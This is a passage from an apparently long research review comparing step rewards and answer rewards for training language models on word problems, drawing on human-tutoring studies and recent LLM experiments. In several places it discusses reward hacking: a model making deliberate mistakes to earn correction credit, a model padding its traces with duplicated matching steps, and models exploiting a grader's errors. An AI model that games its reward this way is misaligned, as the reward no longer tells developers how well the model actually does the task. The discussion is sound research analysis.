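VanLehn notes that human tutors rarely let students make mistakes so that they can practice finding them. Because few human tutors use Mathan's approach, their success is not evidence against it.

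### Whether the gains reach unfamiliar tests

In Anderson and colleagues' theory, a student can solve a new problem if the rules learned in practice also solve it, and the more rules two tasks share, the more transfer there will be. The Lisp tutor, for example, filled in brackets and other punctuation automatically. When its students lost that help, they could still write programs but had some trouble with punctuation, because they had never learned the rules for it.

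The theory also allows other kinds of transfer. Students who practised writing Lisp were also fairly good at working out what Lisp code would produce, which takes different actions but the same understanding of the language. Geometry students who had built proofs as diagrams on the screen could write them in the usual two columns on paper after their teacher explained how the two formats correspond. In the jacket example, however, someone who has practised only multiplying by 0.75 and 1.10 has no rule for finding the original price.

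In the 50 evaluations that Kulik and Fletcher combined, tutors had much larger effects on locally written tests, usually written to match what the tutor taught, than on standardized ones. The average effect was 0.73 in the 38 evaluations that used local tests and 0.13 in the nine that used standardized tests. An effect of 0.13 would move a student only from the 50th percentile to the 55th. The 15 evaluations of Cognitive Tutor, the most widely used of these programs, had average effects of 0.76 on local tests and 0.12 on standardized ones.

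These figures exaggerate the failure to transfer. The evaluations with standardized tests were also larger and mostly involved younger pupils learning mathematics, and any of these differences could reduce the effect. Some evaluations avoid this problem by giving the same pupils both kinds of test, and they found the same pattern. An early algebra tutor had an effect of 0.99 on local tests and 0.36 on standardized ones, and a tutor for seventh graders had effects of 0.71 and 0.18. But the standardized tests mostly asked pupils to recognise the right answer among several options, whereas the tutors taught problem solving. A low score therefore doesn't prove that pupils had only learned a routine, but it does show that a large gain on matched tests is a poor guide to performance on other tests.

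Some tutors have achieved broader gains by changing what students focus on between steps. VanLehn describes Cordillera, a physics tutor that asked conceptual questions during problems, such as whether a rock's kinetic energy reveals the direction of its velocity. It doesn't, because kinetic energy depends on speed but not direction. Students who used Cordillera were no better at calculations than students who used Andes and reflected on each problem afterwards, but they scored 0.50 standard deviations higher on conceptual problems.

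Another tutor, Pyrenees, made students follow a general strategy. They began with the quantity they had to find, chose a principle that contained it, wrote the equation and then repeated these steps for any unknowns the equation introduced. Students who learned probability this way scored 1.17 standard deviations above students who learned it with Andes. Both groups then studied physics with Andes, which didn't require the strategy, and the Pyrenees students finished 1.28 standard deviations ahead. They already led by 0.69 on the test before the physics exercises, which may reflect the strategy's early benefits or an existing difference between the groups. Even so, this is the best sign in these studies that a gain carried over to another subject, and the strategy the students had practised applied to both.

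In *Towards predicting future transfer of learning*, Baker, Gowda and Corbett studied 71 undergraduates who used a genetics tutor for two one-hour sessions. The students learned a standard method for ordering three genes on a chromosome. They were then given transfer problems. One required them to improvise because the method could not solve it, and another required them to reason about four genes. They averaged 85% on the transfer problems, slightly above the 81% they averaged on ordinary problems. The students could clearly adapt what they had learned, but the study had no untutored group to show how much of this was due to the tutor.

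The tutor estimated how likely each student was to know each rule, and updated the estimate after every step. Suppose the estimate is 50%, and that students who know the rule get the step right 90% of the time, while those who don't know it do so 20% of the time. A correct step then raises the estimate to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%, before adjusting for what the student learned from that step. The estimates had a correlation of 0.353 with scores on the transfer test, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

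Baker and colleagues predicted transfer somewhat better, at between 0.407 and 0.435, from how the students behaved. Students tended to transfer less if they often, without first asking for help, got a step wrong on a rule they probably didn't know, or if they rushed on within seconds of a message about a known misconception. Rushing on suggests that they hadn't stopped to work out why they were wrong. The same measures also predicted scores on ordinary problems better than the tutor's estimates did, so they may reflect good learning in general. The students also took a test of how ready they were to learn new material, but Baker and colleagues left predicting those scores to later work.

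### Two predictions for language models

The tutoring research suggests that step rewards should speed up a model's learning more reliably than they broaden it. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with step rewards and the other with answer rewards, and count the attempts each needs to score, say, 80% on similar problems. At that point, they could compare the copies on altered problems, such as finding the coat's original price, and on questions about concepts. The copy with step rewards should need fewer attempts, but the two should score about equally on the new material. If the copy with step rewards scored much higher on the new material, the prediction would be wrong.

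Problems that the model almost never solves would be an exception. Under GRPO, if every attempt at a problem fails, an answer reward gives them all the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. A step reward can still favour the attempts that got further, so it could lead the model to solutions that the other copy never finds, much as step-by-step help got the Lisp students through exercises they would otherwise have left unsolved.

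The other prediction, based on Mathan's work, is that rewarding a model for finding and correcting errors should help it apply what it learned to new problems. A step reward that penalises every wrong line teaches the model to avoid errors, but may do little to teach it to recover from them. To test this, researchers could start some traces with a planted error, such as "the discount and the tax together take 15% off", and reward one copy of the model for finding and fixing it. Another copy would practise the same problems from the beginning, with a reward for each correct step. The copy that practised repairs should do better on unfamiliar problems, where it is more likely to make mistakes.

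The researchers would need to plant the errors themselves, because a model that earned extra credit for every correction could raise its reward by making mistakes on purpose and then fixing them. Experiments on models rewarded for checking their own work come closest to testing this prediction, while direct comparisons of step and answer rewards are relevant to the first prediction.

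## Rewarding steps against rewarding answers on grade-school word problems

The best-known direct comparisons of step and answer rewards use GSM8K, a collection of about 8,800 grade-school word problems that mostly take two to eight steps of arithmetic. Each problem comes with a worked solution, so researchers can compare a model's steps with a correct solution as well as check its answer.

### The first comparison, in 2022

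In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of rewarding steps with rewarding answers, using a model with 70 billion parameters. The model is weak by current standards, but people checked its steps, whereas later studies often use another model for this.

To label steps, annotators read a problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, then identified the first step with a major mistake. A mistake was major if the step stated something incorrect, or if the model could no longer reach the correct solution without undoing it. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and every step from there on as incorrect. About a fifth of the data was discarded because annotators disagreed or the problem was ambiguous, which left 9,856 labelled steps from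 1,560 solutions.

One version of the model learned to imitate GSM8K's worked solutions. Another was given only five worked examples, generated 96 solutions to each problem, and then learned to imitate the ones with the right answer, which is a form of answer reward. In other versions, the model learned to imitate solutions selected by a grader. An answer grader picked the best of 96 whole solutions, or a step grader picked the best of 96 candidates for each step in turn. The step-grader version is the closest to a step reward.

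At test time each model again wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a grader selected one. For each model, people then checked the steps on 200 problems it had answered correctly.

| Training | Selection at test time | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, then answer reward | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
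| Five examples, then answer reward | Answer grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Answer grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Five examples, then answer grader's choices | Answer grader | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then answer reward | Answer grader | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitation, then answer grader's choices | Answer grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then step grader's choices | Step grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

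Rewarding answers produced nearly as many right answers as imitation and needed far less labelling, since an answer is a few tokens long and a worked solution is hundreds. But the right answers came with many more faulty steps. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right answer of 12.

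The answer grader learned only from whether each solution ended in the right answer, yet its judgments of individual steps agreed with the human labels 85% of the time, and with the answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a correct step more easily than it can check the final answer by working it out. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports both the finding and the warning. In that study, models rewarded only for their verdict on a whole solution also got better at locating wrong steps, but the benefit was weaker for agent tasks than for mathematics. One model got worse at locating errors late in training, after its verdicts had improved.

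The 2022 experiment supports step rewards less directly than people often suggest when they cite it. The last three rows of the table differ by only 0.4 percentage points in faulty steps, although only the last uses the step labels. Most of the improvement came from imitating worked solutions and from the answer grader. The figures are also noisy. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find a fault and 31.7% if one was enough. Under the same two rules, the 11.4% would be 4.8% and 18.0%.

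Imitation also differs from step rewards in that the model copies someone else's solutions and gets no feedback on its own. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) compared imitation with answer rewards on abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for some facts. Answer rewards did better on every held-out task with one model and on 9 of 11 with another. We therefore can't infer the effect of step rewards from results for imitation, particularly on new material.

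Uesato and colleagues also tested their models, without further training, on less familiar problems, using pre-algebra questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. All the models got between 60% and 70% of the answers wrong, with no noticeable pattern by type of supervision. This fits the prediction from the tutoring research that feedback on steps improves performance more reliably on practised problems than on unfamiliar ones. It isn't strong confirmation, because they scored only the answers on this test and may have missed differences in the working.

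### Five reward mixes for one small model

In July 2026, Palandye and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, five times with GRPO and changing only λ, the weight of the step reward against the answer reward. Their step reward is the share of steps that match a calculation in the reference solution.

They measured accuracy on all 1,319 test problems and examined the traces of four of the models on 45 problems, split equally among easy, medium and hard. They counted a trace as valid if it had no contradictions, invalid transformations or unsupported jumps.

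| Reward | λ | Right answers | Valid traces | Average difference in steps from the reference | Matching steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 1 | 63.73% | 22% | 6.49 | 64% |
| Mostly steps | 0.9 | 61.10% | 60% | 3.49 | 84% |
| Half and half | 0.5 | 57.40% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Mostly answers | 0.1 | 49.30% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Answers only | 0 | 53.75% | 40% | 3.64 | 77% |
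| No training | – | 33.13% | 56% | 3.00 | 79% |

The model rewarded only for steps solved about 130 more problems than the one rewarded only for answers, but its written reasoning was the worst of the four models. The paper's detailed results contradict two claims in its abstract, that the steps-only reward led to higher step validity than the answers-only reward and that it led to traces closer to the reference length.

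When only steps were rewarded, 10 of the 45 traces were valid, compared with 18 when only answers were rewarded and 27 with the 0.9 mixture. The 8-trace gap between the two pure rewards could easily be luck, but the 17-trace gap between steps only and the mixture is harder to explain that way.

### How accuracy can rise while the working gets worse

A reward that only checks calculations against a reference ignores most of what a trace contains. Suppose a model writes this about the jacket: "80 × 0.75 = 60, so the discount is $60. Then 60 × 1.10 = 66, so the customer saves $66 and pays $66." Both calculations match the reference, so the trace can receive the full reward even though its statements about the discount and the saving are false and contradict each other. Training on this reward therefore doesn't discourage such statements.

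A steps-only reward still helps with accuracy. The last calculation in a reference solution normally gives the answer, so rewarding only the steps also partly rewards the answer. Unlike an answer reward, it can also teach the model something when every attempt at a problem fails, which happens often with a weak model.

The extra length probably comes from the way the reward counts steps. A trace with one matching step and one wrong one scores 1/2. If repeats count, writing the matching step three times raises the score to 3/4 without any progress on the problem. Palandye and colleagues saw the steps-only model duplicate steps and drift off course before returning to the right calculation. They penalized long traces to discourage this. For a four-step problem, the penalty starts above six steps, whereas a trace 6.49 steps too long has ten or eleven.

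Oddly, the steps-only model matched a smaller share of reference calculations than the untrained model did, even though its reward measured that share. Padding may have lowered that share, but training should have discouraged padding. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is safer to conclude that this reward improved answers than to explain how it did so.

Repeating the experiment would also show how much the scores vary between runs, since Palandye and colleagues trained each model only once. The mixture with 10% step reward did worse than rewarding answers alone. They attribute this to conflicting signals, but an unlucky run could also explain it. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify the errors in the traces, and they acknowledge that people might have judged differently. The untrained baseline is also unclear, because they describe it as answering directly without reasoning, yet they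 score its traces. If it wrote no reasoning in the accuracy test, part of the 30-point gain comes from letting the trained model write out its working.

All the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so even a solid ten-point advantage would not be evidence of far transfer. Solving them is comparable to solving the jacket problem with boots at a different price. The tests included nothing like the coat problem, which requires finding the original price.

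Steps-only training can also fail outright. *PRPO* (2026) reports that models collapsed when rewarded only by a step grader's scores. If the early parts of traces tend to score below average, training makes the model less likely to write them, even when the solution needs them. *PRPO* argues that this could happen even with perfect step scores. Palandye and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each trace a single score. They also used fixed reference solutions, which a model can't exploit in the ways it can learn to exploit a trained grader.

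### Whether answer rewards already improve the steps

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding answers alone teaches models sound reasoning, which would make it unnecessary to score the steps. Earlier that year, Yang Yue and colleagues had compared models before and after answer-reward training, counting a problem as solved if any of K attempts gave the right answer. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up when K was large. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce.

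Wen and colleagues object that an untrained model often reaches right answers through flawed reasoning. They therefore count a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both a right answer and a correct trace. (Palandye and colleagues use almost the same name for their accuracy figure, "CoT-Pass@1", but it counts only answers.)

Their theoretical argument is short. Let p be the share of a model's traces that are valid, α the chance that a valid trace gives the right answer, and β the chance that an invalid one does. The mean reward is pα + (1 − p)β. With many attempts per problem and a standard deviation of σ, GRPO gives these average pushes:

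- valid traces: (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ
- invalid traces: −p(α − β) ÷ σ

Training makes valid traces more likely as long as they reach the correct answer more often than invalid ones do (α > β). For example, if half the traces are valid, and valid traces succeed 90% of the time and invalid ones 30%, the average normalized advantage is about +0.61 for valid traces and −0.61 for invalid ones.

The argument is sound, but it concerns averages. In the same example, an invalid trace that happens to reach the right answer gets a push of +0.82. The argument also depends on α being greater than β, which Wen and colleagues admit may not hold. That condition fails for the jacket taxed on its full price, where adding the percentages always gives the right answer. It can also fail for a weak model. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses models that must choose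 a sequence of subtasks. Training reinforces a choice only if it makes eventual success more likely. A weak model may make so many later mistakes that a correct early step doesn't help, and training can then settle on a faulty method.

Wen and colleagues tested their claim on a 32-billion-parameter model before and after answer-reward training. On the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the trained model scored higher on their stricter measure at every number of attempts they allowed, up to 1,024. The difference was smaller on two easier collections because the untrained model could already solve most of the problems. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems and answers in freer forms, and this result is at least as informative about transfer as the gains on AIME. Wen and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement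 to a mismatch with the training data, which consisted of mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

They also repeated the training and found that the share of right answers backed by correct reasoning rose from the start. But even after the model answered nearly all the easier training questions correctly, a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. The formula suggests why. Once every attempt at a problem gives the right answer, the rewards are all equal, so GRPO does not reinforce sound traces more than flawed ones.

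A smaller model judged these traces, because checking them all by hand would have cost too much. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each trace and manually checked some of the hardest cases. But a judge may accept working that only looks orderly. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes a coherent trace, in which a check finds no errors in the individual steps, from a valid one, which is logically sound as a whole. For example, "80 − 20 = 60; 10% of 80 is 8; 60 + 8 = 68" contains no arithmetic mistakes, but it applies the 10% tax to 80 instead of the reduced price of 60.

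Samineni and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with a reward for correct answers. They used GPT-4o to check the reasoning traces for false premises, false rules, arithmetic mistakes and badly formatted answers. Of the problems the model solved only after training, about 85% had an error-free trace. Of the problems it solved both before and after training, 96% had an error-free trace after training, a higher share than before. Palandye and colleagues later used the same training setup.

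These figures appear to support Wen and colleagues, but they are unreliable. Samineni and colleagues counted a trace as coherent only if its answer was right, so the untrained model was guaranteed to score 0% on the first group of problems. GPT-4o also agreed with human labels on only 57.8% of a test set in which half the traces had no errors, so a judge that always answered "no error" would have scored about 50%. Leaving out traces with wrong answers also kept them from measuring how often a coherent trace ends in a wrong answer. Their distinction is a good reason to be cautious about automated judges, but their experiment doesn't show how large the problem is. It may be considerable on harder material. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) cites a benchmark in which 51.8% of correct answers to olympiad-level problems had invalid traces.

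Other results from GSM8K are less favourable to answer rewards. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), training on answers alone raised accuracy but made the intermediate arithmetic less correct and less consistent. Adding a reward for claims that a program could check preserved the accuracy and substantially improved the reasoning. Palandye and colleagues' answers-only model also produced fewer valid traces than the untrained model, 18 against 25, though a gap this small could be chance. Wen and colleagues' model was about 64 times the size of Palandye and colleagues', so the theory's caveat about weak models could explain the disagreement. The two judges may also have applied different standards.

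A model may also not use the reasoning it writes out. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces off at successive points and made the model answer immediately. If the final answer is already as likely near the start of the trace as at the end, the reasoning in between has little influence on it. After they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle by rewarding correct answers, this influence had fallen on 19 of them. On 18, the answer was in effect fixed before the reasoning began. However, the influence grew where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

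This matters for step rewards too, since they score a trace's text, not its influence on the answer. A model could in principle learn to write sound steps that its answer doesn't depend on. Yu and colleagues prevented this, without reducing accuracy, by also rewarding traces that affect the answer and traces from which another model can work it out.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the internal activations of a one-billion-parameter model. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's accuracy by 3.3 points but did not change how its activations represented a planted arithmetical error. This evidence isn't conclusive, since it covers one type of error in one small model, but it suggests that a model's answers can improve without it better understanding what makes a step wrong.

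### Longer problems and other subjects

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) made the most controlled comparison of step and answer rewards on problems beyond the training range, in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch, so they knew everything the models had seen. The first stage of training used artificial word problems with 2 to 10 operations, the reward stage used problems with 11 to 14, and the test included problems with up to 20. A program checked the value of each quantity in a reasoning trace and which other quantities it depended on.

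Adding step checks to the answer reward raised the success rate on problems with 15 to 20 operations by 4% to 5%. A mixture of 80% step reward and 20% answer reward gave the best balance, and a stricter rule that rewarded a right answer only if every step was correct brought further gains. These gains are evidence of transfer to longer problems. However, Zhang, Neubig and Yue counted a solution as successful only if both its steps and its answer were correct, so the test partly measured what the step reward had trained. The longer problems also combine familiar operations in longer chains. In the jacket example, this would mean adding more discounts and taxes, but not requiring the model to work backwards.

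Outside arithmetic, rewarding steps can lose its advantage over rewarding answers. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions that require it to link several facts. The step reward measured how many of the terms on the correct chain of facts appeared in the trace. This measure is even looser than matching calculations, because a trace can mention the right disease and gene without connecting them properly. After initial training by imitation, the model reached 79.29% with the step reward alone and 79.46% with the answer reward alone. Combining the step reward with a heavy penalty for wrong answers gave 82.20%, but combining it with an ordinary answer reward gave only 68.03%, so small changes in the reward mattered more than the choice between steps and answers.

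A larger model trained with the best combination also did well on questions that linked four or five facts, although its training questions linked at most three. It beat a model trained only by imitation by 7.5 points on four-fact questions and 11.1 points on five-fact ones. But the comparison did not include a model rewarded only for correct answers, so the gain could come from training with any reward.

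No 2026 study appears to have trained otherwise identical models with rewards for steps and for answers, then compared them on problems with a different structure. The 2022 pre-algebra test is still one of the few to compare types of supervision on a different set of problems, and the type of supervision made no visible difference in that test.

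## Whether a step grader trained on mathematics can judge unfamiliar work

Palandye and colleagues could reward steps by comparing them with reference solutions because GSM8K includes one for every problem. Unfamiliar problems usually have no reference solution, so developers need a step grader. The reward then depends on what that grader has learned.

Suppose a model writes four traces for the coat that costs $99 after a 25% cut and 10% tax. Three divide by 1.10 and then by 0.75. The fourth uses the fact that every dollar of the original price becomes $0.825, so the coat cost 99 ÷ 0.825, or $120. All four are valid, but the grader was trained on fewer solutions like the fourth and scores it 0.8, while the others get 0.9. If these scores are the whole reward, GRPO gives each of the usual traces a push of +0.58 and the unusual one −1.73. These are the same pushes as in the jacket example where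 one answer out of four was wrong, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. A grader that consistently scores familiar-looking steps slightly higher can therefore steer a model as strongly as the difference between right and wrong answers.

Step graders can also score unfamiliar work too highly. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* describes how this happens when a wider search for solutions runs into unfamiliar partial solutions.

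### The 2023 test on new exams

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that step graders can handle new material. The OpenAI team collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative and stopped at the first negative one. They could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, so that they would not favour one method. Most of the solutions they saw had a wrong answer but a high score from the current version of the grader, because these were the most useful for training it.

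A model based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The step grader scored each solution by estimating the probability that each step was correct and multiplying these estimates. The solution it scored highest had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. An answer grader did only slightly better than choosing the most common answer.

The two graders had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. They trained the small graders on the same solutions, using labels from the large step grader. Step labels worked better than labels for whole solutions at every amount of data they tried.

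The test of the large graders on new material used recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high school students take for college credit, and the AMC mathematics competitions. These exams came out after the model's training text was collected, so the model could not have memorised the questions. Each method chose from 100 solutions to each problem.

| Exam | Problems | Most common answer | Answer grader | Step grader |
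|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The answer grader did better than picking the most common answer on the AMC, whose problems most resemble its training material, but worse on the three AP exams. The step grader did better on all four exams. Each exam has few problems, and the 17.8-point gap between the graders in calculus amounts to eight questions, but the overall pattern favours step labels.

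The step grader's ability transferred to work that was moderately different from its training material. The questions were new and some came from other sciences, but exam questions in physics and chemistry still involve a lot of calculation. The grader also made mistakes on mathematics. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The model being graded counted five ways out of 30 for the bags to end up with the same contents, which gives a probability of 1/6. But Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him and can return either, so there are ten ways and the probability is 1/3. The faulty step sounds reasonable, and the grader accepted it.

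In this experiment, Lightman and colleagues deliberately left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged and used the grader only to choose among solutions it could already produce. People often cite the experiment as evidence for step rewards, but it can't show what the model would have learned from the grader's scores. Later work did train models on such scores, with varied results. *ScalePRM* (2025) found higher accuracy than with answer checking, while *Reward Under Attack* found that models exploited the grader's mistakes.

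### Fourteen subjects and four kinds of grader

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, compared step and answer graders over a much wider range of subjects. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 categories, including law, history, health and engineering. They built two versions of each grader, one that outputs only scores and one that writes out a check of the solution before giving its verdict.

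On mathematics, their results agreed with the earlier ones. Among graders that output only scores, the step grader chose better solutions than the answer grader. This advantage disappeared across the 14 categories. The table shows how often each method picked a right answer from 16 attempts by each of five models.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Most common answer | Answer grader, score only | Step grader, score only | Answer grader, written check | Step grader, written check |
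|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |

The answer grader that wrote out its check performed best in every comparison. It was instructed to verify the solution step by step, so it also examined the steps. Unlike the step grader, it was trained with labels that concerned only the final answer.

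Lee and colleagues argue that step graders have trouble with long traces. A step grader must judge many steps, and wrongly rejecting just one can make it reject a sound solution. If it wrongly rejects 3% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject 14% of sound five-step solutions and 46% of sound twenty-step ones.

They also prove more generally that, for a trace with T steps, the expected squared error in the logarithm of a step grader's score is at least (σ² − 2kρ) × T. Here σ² is the average variance of the error on a single step, and 2kρ allows for errors on steps up to k apart partly cancelling out. For answer graders, they derive a limit that doesn't depend on trace length. But they get this limit by assuming that an answer grader's errors vary no more on long traces than on short ones, which the proof doesn't test.

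The measurements partly support the argument. Both step graders fell further behind the answer graders as traces got longer. Across subjects, however, the correlation between average trace length and the benefit of using the grader was −0.61 for the step grader with a written check and only −0.06 for the one without, so length explains little of the variation in the second grader's benefit.

Step graders also tend to reject traces that contain a mistake but still reach the right answer. Such traces made up 15.3% of ProcessBench, a collection of mathematics solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. Rejecting them is a fault if the aim is to find right answers, but less clearly so if the aim is to reward sound reasoning, since the model may have reached the answer by luck rather than by correcting its mistake. The table counts only right answers, so it can't show which grader better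 recognises valid traces.

Poor labels could also explain part of the score-only step grader's weak results outside mathematics. People labelled the steps in the mathematics data, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled those for the 14 categories. Its instructions, which came from an earlier project, were to mark a step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort, such as detailed calculations or obscure references. A grader trained on these labels may therefore learn to penalise correct steps that were hard for the labelling model to check. When Lee and colleagues deliberately corrupted some human labels in the mathematics data, the score-only step grader got much worse.

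All these graders were trained on the 14 categories, so the comparison doesn't show how a grader trained only on mathematics would do. *ContextPRM* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine non-mathematical subjects from the same collection. Using graders focused on mathematics to weight the votes for each answer improved accuracy by only 0.5% over an ordinary majority vote. The gain was 2.2% with a grader trained on several subjects, and 6.5% with one trained to judge whether each step follows coherently from the last. In an unfamiliar subject, coherence is easier to recognise than truth, but a coherent trace can still be wrong.

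### From mathematics to code

Graders trained on mathematics do much better with computer programs. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one step grader on mathematics and another on code, starting from the same 72-billion-parameter model. Each grader then chose among programs that three models had written for four sets of programming problems. The mathematics grader did better in eight of the 12 comparisons, the code grader did better in two, and they tied in two.

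With a 7-billion-parameter coding model on LiveCodeBench, a majority vote among eight programs solved 15.6% of the problems. The code grader raised this to 18.7% and the mathematics grader to 22.6%. If graders could judge only the kind of work they had trained on, the code grader should have clearly outperformed the mathematics grader.

But the mathematics grader may have had better labels. Chen and colleagues drew on Lightman and colleagues' human labels and another collection, and kept only steps where several models agreed about the location of the error. For code, they describe only labels from a language model. Both graders were also built on a large model that had presumably been trained on a great deal of code, so the mathematics grader had probably seen programs before, though not in its labels. The other mathematics graders had probably seen law and history in training too, so earlier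 exposure can't be the whole explanation. Programs are more like mathematics than law and history are, because each step has a definite effect that a grader can work out.

Chen and colleagues also measured how similarly different solutions activated a model's parameters. The similarity between mathematics and code solutions rose from 26.75 to 30.95 after the mathematics grader selected solutions in both subjects. In one example, the grader gave higher scores to passages where the model reconsidered its work. They take this as a sign that the grader favors reasoning patterns common to both subjects. It could equally favor a certain style of writing, and the similarity measure can't distinguish the two.

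The benefit was smallest for QwQ-32B-Preview, the only one of the three models that writes long traces in which it rechecks its own reasoning. On one set of problems, both graders chose worse programs than a majority vote did.

### Traces from newer reasoning models

In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found this weakness in mathematics too. They tested step graders on seven language models. The graders improved results for models that write conventional solutions, but not for reasoning models, whose results they sometimes made worse. Reasoning models write about familiar mathematics in an unfamiliar style. They comment on their own thinking, for instance by doubting a result or proposing another approach, which conventional solutions rarely do.

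Dontsov and colleagues examined the activations inside Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the step grader that Zhang and colleagues built, to find out what it responds to. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent each pattern of activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Researchers can then see which text activates each feature. Of the reasoning features that Dontsov and colleagues analysed, 80% responded to formatting, such as spaces, punctuation and special characters, rather than mathematical content.

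Counting features doesn't measure their influence, so this figure doesn't mean that formatting determines 80% of the score. A few mathematical features could matter more than many formatting ones. The grader must also detect something about the mathematics, because Zhang and colleagues report that its two versions score 73.5 and 78.3 out of 100 on ProcessBench. This score combines accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions, so a grader can't do well by accepting or rejecting everything. Formatting and correctness probably went together in the training data, so the grader learned to use both. Like Benny's decimal-point rule, the formatting shortcut stops working when the material changes.

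If such a grader supplied the reward, a reasoning model might learn to stop rechecking its work, even where rechecking had helped it find mistakes. It would then write solutions more like those the grader was trained on without getting any better at mathematics.

### Graders that reason before they score

One remedy is to have the grader write out its reasoning about each step before giving a verdict. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built such a grader, ThinkPRM, in *Process Reward Models That Think*. They had a reasoning model check solutions from Lightman and colleagues' collection and kept 1,000 written checks whose verdicts all matched the human labels. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate those checks, using about 8,000 step labels. For comparison, they trained the same model to output only scores, using all 712,000 labels in the training set.

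ThinkPRM and the score-only grader both learned only from mathematics. Khalifa and colleagues then used them to choose answers to 86 doctoral-level physics questions and solutions to 200 programming problems. ThinkPRM, trained with about 1% of the labels, did better by 8 percentage points in physics and 4.5 in programming. The physics gap amounts to only about seven questions, and it was this large partly because the score-only grader got much worse when it had 32 solutions to choose from.

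The underlying model must already have known physics, since eight thousand labels for mathematical steps can't have taught it. Writing out a check let the grader apply that knowledge. The training seems mostly to have made it better at sticking to the task of checking. Before training, the models that Khalifa and colleagues asked to check solutions often got stuck in loops, tried to solve the problem themselves or never reached a verdict. The score-only grader had to learn from the labels which steps to accept, and what it learned evidently carried over less well.

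Writing a check doesn't guarantee that a grader will judge steps well. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, the step grader that used this approach came last of the four graders for three of the five models. Their training method kept a written check only if its verdicts matched the step labels. Just 28% of the traces had a check that passed, and long traces were the least likely to have one. Loosening this rule raised the share to 45.5% but improved the choice of answers by only about half a point, so the loss of long traces may not be the main cause of the grader's poor results. Khalifa and colleagues also noticed that once ThinkPRM judges one step to be wrong, it becomes more likely to reject the steps after it.

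Graders that write out a check are also slow, which is a drawback if they are to supply rewards, because training requires scores for many traces. In Lee and colleagues' tests, they took roughly 60 to 110 times as long per trace as graders that output only scores.

### Learning to judge steps from verdicts alone

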